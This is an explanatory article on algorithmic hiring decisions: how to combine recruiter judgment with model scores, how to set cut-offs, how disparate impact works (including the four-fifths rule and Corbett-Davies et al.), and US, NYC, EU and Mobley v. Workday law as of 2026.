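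Better-designed advice can also help. McLaughlin and Spiess tested this in an online game with 25 imaginary applicants for jobs in engineering, sales and communications. Players knew which job each applicant wanted, and the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. Either fact alone was enough to get 76% of decisions right. Every engineer was a good hire, so players needed no advice about them. One algorithm recommended hiring a personality type if at least half of its applicants were good. Another applied the same rule without counting the engineers, so it recommended against a type that had reached half only because of them.

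Players did better with advice designed for the cases they found hard. Players using the most successful algorithm beat both unassisted players and the best possible algorithm working alone. The game divided knowledge cleanly between player and algorithm, which isn't true of recruiters and CV-reading software, and it treated both types of error as equally serious. The lesson for employers is to build the model around the decisions that recruiters get wrong, because a model with the best overall accuracy may mostly repeat what recruiters already know.

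Another option is to let the recruiter judge the evidence and leave the combining to code. The recruiter records only whether the letter is convincing, and the code multiplies the model's odds by 3 if it is or by 0.5 if it isn't. This avoids the radiologists' arithmetic mistakes, provided the firm has estimated those ratios from past applicants. Agarwal and colleagues warn that people may change what they report once they know how a system will use it. A recruiter who wants to see a particular applicant could call a dull letter convincing.

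Learned deferral uses past cases to decide whether the model or a person should handle each new one. For each kind of case, the software estimates the expected loss for both options and chooses the one with the lower loss. This can go wrong if people behave differently once they receive only the difficult cases, or if they trust the model more because it handles the easy ones.

A recruiter who rejects every applicant with a career break has no recorded mistakes in that group, because the firm never sees how those applicants would have performed. Software trained on these records would rate that recruiter as the best judge of such applicants and send them all to him or her, to be rejected. To learn who should judge which applicants, the firm has to interview some of the people its recruiters would reject, just as it does with those its model would reject.

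## How does discrimination law limit the choice of cut-off?

A firm that applies the same 5% cut-off to everyone will usually invite a larger share of some groups than of others. In the United States, the firm can face a discrimination claim over that gap, but it can also face one if it sets a different cut-off for each group to close the gap.

### Why one cut-off gives unequal selection rates

Suppose a tool's scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in two groups, and group B's average is 0.3 standard deviations below group A's. The share of each group that the employer selects depends on the cut-off:

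| Cut-off, relative to group A's average | Group A selected | Group B selected | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below | 84.1% | 75.8% | 0.90 |
| At the average | 50.0% | 38.2% | 0.76 |
| 1 standard deviation above | 15.9% | 9.7% | 0.61 |

Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest rate of any group. This tool therefore passes at the lowest cut-off and fails at the other two. It passes only if the employer selects at least about 60% of group A.

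As the cut-off rises, the two groups' rejection rates move closer together in relative terms, while their selection rates move further apart. Members of group B are about 1.5 times as likely to be rejected as members of group A at the lowest cut-off, but 1.07 times as likely at the highest. A strict employer therefore looks worse than a lenient one partly because the rule compares selection rates, not rejection rates.

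An employer's error costs affect the ratio because they determine the cut-off. Suppose the 1,000 applicants in the earlier four-group example come from two demographic groups of 500:

| Chance of being suitable | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 | 40 |
| 15% | 110 | 90 |
| 8% | 150 | 150 |
| 1.5% | 180 | 220 |

With its 5% cut-off, the firm invites 64% of group A and 56% of group B, a ratio of 0.875. The ratio falls to 0.76 with a 10% cut-off and to 0.67 with a 20% cut-off. For this firm, a cut-off that is too strict costs more and makes the two groups' invitation rates less equal.

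Error rates also differ between the groups, even though the probabilities are accurate for both. At a 5% cut-off, the firm misses 4.9% of the suitable applicants in group A and 7.4% of those in group B, because more of group B's suitable applicants are in the lowest band.

### The argument for a single cut-off

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, study the same problem in bail decisions. In their model, jailing a defendant before trial prevents a violent crime if the defendant would otherwise have committed one, and every detention has the same cost, c, measured in crimes prevented. The expected net benefit of detaining someone with risk p is p − c, so the best policy is to detain everyone whose risk is at least c, regardless of group.

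The same reasoning applies to the firm. An applicant's group may help the firm estimate p, but once p is accurate, the group gives no further reason to invite or reject them.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues require the decision-maker to detain an equal share of each group, or an equal share of the people in each group who would not have committed a violent crime. They prove that the best policy under either requirement sets a cut-off for each group, and these cut-offs almost always differ. They usually differ even if the groups have the same average risk, because risks may be more spread out in one group than in the other.

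Equalising the selection rates would add at least $24,000 to the example firm's expected loss. The cheapest way to do it is to turn away 40 applicants from group A who each have an 8% chance of being suitable, which benefits nobody in group B. Inviting 40 more people from group B's lowest band would also equalise the rates, but would add $28,000.

The loss was larger in data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues applied a single cut-off that detained 30% of defendants, it detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Equalising the two groups' overall detention rates, while still detaining 30% of all defendants, increased violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 9%. Equalising the rates among those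 who did not go on to commit a violent crime increased it by 7%.

### Where the argument can fail

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a survey of fairness definitions, explains that a single cut-off is best only if the scores are close to the true probabilities, and that the right cut-off depends on whose gains and losses the decision-maker counts.

A model can be calibrated for every group and still be much worse at distinguishing between applicants in one of them. Suppose the firm's model can't distinguish between applicants in group B at all, perhaps because it has no data on their previous employers. It gives all 500 the group's average score, about 9%. They all get an interview if the cut-off is 5%, but none do if it is 10%, even though a better model would have scored 130 of them above 10%.

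Corbett-Davies and colleagues show how someone could deliberately discriminate while using calibrated scores and the same cut-off for everyone. A decision-maker who wants to release every white defendant labels them all "average risk", which is below the cut-off, and uses detailed information only for Black defendants. Checking calibration within each group would not reveal the problem. An employer therefore also needs to check whether its model ignores useful evidence about some applicants. Using that evidence would reduce the employer's own losses too.

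Biased outcome data is harder to detect. In the earlier example, interviewers passed 90% of suitable men but only 60% of suitable women, so a single cut-off for the chance of passing held women to a higher standard. The Florida data may have a similar fault. Among defendants with a risk score of seven out of ten, 60% of those who were white and 61% of those who were Black were arrested again. If police are quicker to arrest one group for the same behaviour, similar arrest rates don't imply similar rates of crime.

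The loss from an error can also differ between people. Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume that the loss doesn't vary from one violent crime to another or from one detention to another, though their results can accommodate differences. An employer that counts applicants' losses might choose a lower cut-off for people who have been unemployed for a long time, because another rejection may harm them more. This argument supports taking individual losses into account, which doesn't require a separate cut-off for each race or sex.

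Other definitions of fairness also have problems. At a 5% cut-off, 16.4% of the people the firm interviews from group A are suitable, compared with 14.8% from group B. The firm could equalise these shares by inviting 38 more people from group A's lowest band, at an expected cost of $26,600. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, 2022) proves that when such shares must be equal, the best policy sometimes selects the least promising members of one group.

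Most of these objections are reasons to improve the probabilities or reconsider the costs. With accurate probabilities and equal costs, a firm that uses separate cut-offs rejects some applicants in favour of others who are less likely to be suitable.

### US law on separate cut-offs

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main US law against employment discrimination. A 1991 amendment to it, codified in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, bars employers from adjusting the scores of "employment related tests", or using different cut-offs for them, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to "race norming", which converted applicants' scores into percentiles within their own racial group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a proposed method of "repairing" algorithms' risk scores that makes the same conversion.

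Arguing that a model that scores CVs is not a test would probably not help an employer, because another 1991 provision makes it unlawful for race, sex or any of the other listed characteristics to be a motivating factor in an employment practice. Age is not on the list, but a separate federal law covers it.

Because the law bans separate cut-offs, the firm must exclude them before it compares expected losses. The ban can be expensive. Suppose a missed candidate costs $9,000 instead of $19,000, so the right cut-off is 10% and the selection ratio is 0.76. Replacing four applicants from group A who each have a 15% chance with four from group B who each have an 8% chance would raise the ratio to 0.81 and the expected loss by only $2,800. This swap is illegal if the groups are races or sexes. Lowering the cut-off to 8% for everyone would raise the ratio to 0.875, but the 300 extra interviews would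 add $60,000 to the expected loss.

### When a single cut-off can still be unlawful

An employer can also be liable for disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms one group. Under Title VII, the claimant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Even then, the employer can lose if it refuses to adopt an alternative practice that meets the statute's requirements. Title VII does not require employers to give any group preferential treatment just because the numbers are unbalanced.

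Unequal selection rates therefore create a legal risk, even though they are not unlawful in themselves. The firm can count this risk as an expected cost. In the last example, lowering everyone's cut-off from 10% to 8% reduces that expected cost by $60,000 if it makes the firm three percentage points less likely to lose a $2 million case.

Calculating expected loss can also help a firm justify its cut-off, or help someone else challenge it. If the original firm, whose missed candidates cost $19,000 each, used a cut-off of 20%, a claimant could point out that a 5% cut-off would select more evenly across groups and reduce the firm's costs by $580,000. But a court might give little weight to such rough estimates.

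The four-fifths rule comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* in the Code of Federal Regulations. Under the guidelines, federal agencies treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer can justify it. The four-fifths ratio is a rule of thumb, so a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if there are few applicants.

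The guidelines also cover cut-offs, which should normally be reasonable and consistent with what employers expect of acceptable workers. A higher cut-off may be appropriate if applicants below it have little chance of being hired anyway, but the employer should consider its adverse impact. This guidance concerns how good an applicant must be, which belongs in the definition of "suitable" in the firm's calculation. The 5% is the minimum probability that an applicant meets that standard.

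Lowering a cut-off for everyone doesn't always prevent a discrimination claim. In 1978 Connecticut gave 329 candidates a written test for promotion to supervisor. Black candidates scored 6.7 percentage points lower than white candidates on average, according to a court opinion published by Justia, and a pass mark of 70 would have excluded a disproportionate share of them. The state set the mark at 65, but the pass rates were still 54% for Black candidates and 80% for white ones, a ratio of 0.68. It then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. In 1982 the Supreme Court decided in *Connecticut v. Teal* that this final result was no defence to a claim about the test, so an employer can still be liable for a discriminatory screening test even if its final selections are balanced.

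### Disparate impact in 2026

The federal government now rejects much of this approach. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion from its Office of Legal Counsel that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional. The office argues that liability for unequal results alone pushes employers to make decisions based on race.

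On this view, an employer needs to show only that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps to serve a valid business purpose. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026) would require claimants to show, from the start of a case, that the practice itself caused the difference. Claimants would also need specific evidence of an available alternative that is equally effective and has less impact. A firm with a 19-to-1 ratio of error costs and a 20% cut-off could still be vulnerable, because a 5% cut-off would be better for the firm.

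The opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out. Title VII has not changed, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution* (2026) notes that private claims and state-law claims remain possible. Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the opinion misdescribes how courts assess disparate impact and misreads the statute, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026).

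The federal government is also moving away from the guidelines. The federal personnel office removed references to them from its hiring rules on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The government's schedule projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review, but other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. Rescinding them would remove the EEOC's four-fifths rule, but people could still sue under the statute.

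Employers now also face more legal risk if they try to close a gap. The opinion, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), treats even race-neutral actions as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to change the racial balance. The commentary, which supports the opinion, predicts that the EEOC will sue firms that made race-conscious decisions to avoid disparate-impact claims. The EEOC has also withdrawn its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, and Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on them as a defence.

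Under the Justice Department's view, a firm could therefore face legal trouble for lowering its cut-off from 10% to 8% to interview more people of one race. It could defend the same change much more easily if the reason was that missed candidates cost more than it had thought. Before it looks at the selection rates, a firm should record how it estimated its costs.

### New York City and Connecticut

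New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses an automated hiring tool. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. But the law sets no minimum ratio or maximum gap between those rates, so the four-percentage-point limit that Amin attributes to it in the study of a CV-screening system doesn't exist.

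The published ratio may not describe the employer's own decisions. If a tool produces scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for everyone in the data. For the two normal distributions at the start of this section, with groups of equal size, the audit would give a ratio of 0.79 whether the employer's own cut-off produces a ratio of 0.90 or 0.61.

The law requires the firm to pay for an audit and notices, but this cost is the same at every cut-off, so it doesn't affect which one the firm chooses. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), a firm that ignores the law can face penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. But a state comptroller's audit published in December 2025 found the city's enforcement ineffective. Mills also reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 prevents employers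 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, so an employer there can't avoid responsibility for a cut-off by saying that the software chose it.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Providers must manage the software's risks, check their training data for possible biases, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Employers must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system and keep its logs. They must also tell applicants they are using it. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

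The Act doesn't set a cut-off or a permitted selection ratio, although separate EU laws against indirect discrimination can make an unjustified gap between groups unlawful. The Act affects the calculation mainly by adding the cost of oversight, which would hardly change the cut-off. If the firm paid $10 to have someone check each rejection, the cut-off would fall from 5% to 4.95%.

The people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output, override it and stay aware that people tend to rely on it too much. An employer can formally meet these requirements without improving any decisions. In the experiment described earlier, most people who chose candidates with the help of biased recommendations followed the bias.

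### Mobley v. Workday

An employer's vendor may be liable as well. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the discrimination case against Workday to proceed on the theory that the company acts as an agent of employers who delegate the rejection of applicants to its software. She dismissed the alternative theory that Workday is an employment agency. She was deciding only whether the allegations could go forward, and did not find that Workday had discriminated or that its software had rejected anyone.

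According to Morgan's *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit* (2026), in June 2026 she also allowed claims under California's civil rights law to proceed. Workday, which is based in California, had argued that this law didn't apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge had called that position "odd" because it seemed to subject the company to "the laws of all 50 states and countries around the world".

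Ahead of the March 2027 hearing on whether applicants can sue as a group, Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI features scored, sorted or screened most of the people who joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny, the company also says that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data didn't include it, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections.

Workday also argues from the applicants' own statements, which describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This weakens the inference that any particular rejection came from the software. It doesn't show that the features had no effect, because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. Testing for an effect would require comparing how often similar older and younger applicants progressed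 with the features on and off.

If the agent theory succeeds, a vendor will have to include possible discrimination claims in its costs. It might refuse to let customers choose very strict cut-offs, or charge more for them. A vendor that supplies only a probability and leaves the cut-off to each employer could argue more convincingly that it didn't make the decision, but it could still be responsible if the probabilities were less accurate for one group.
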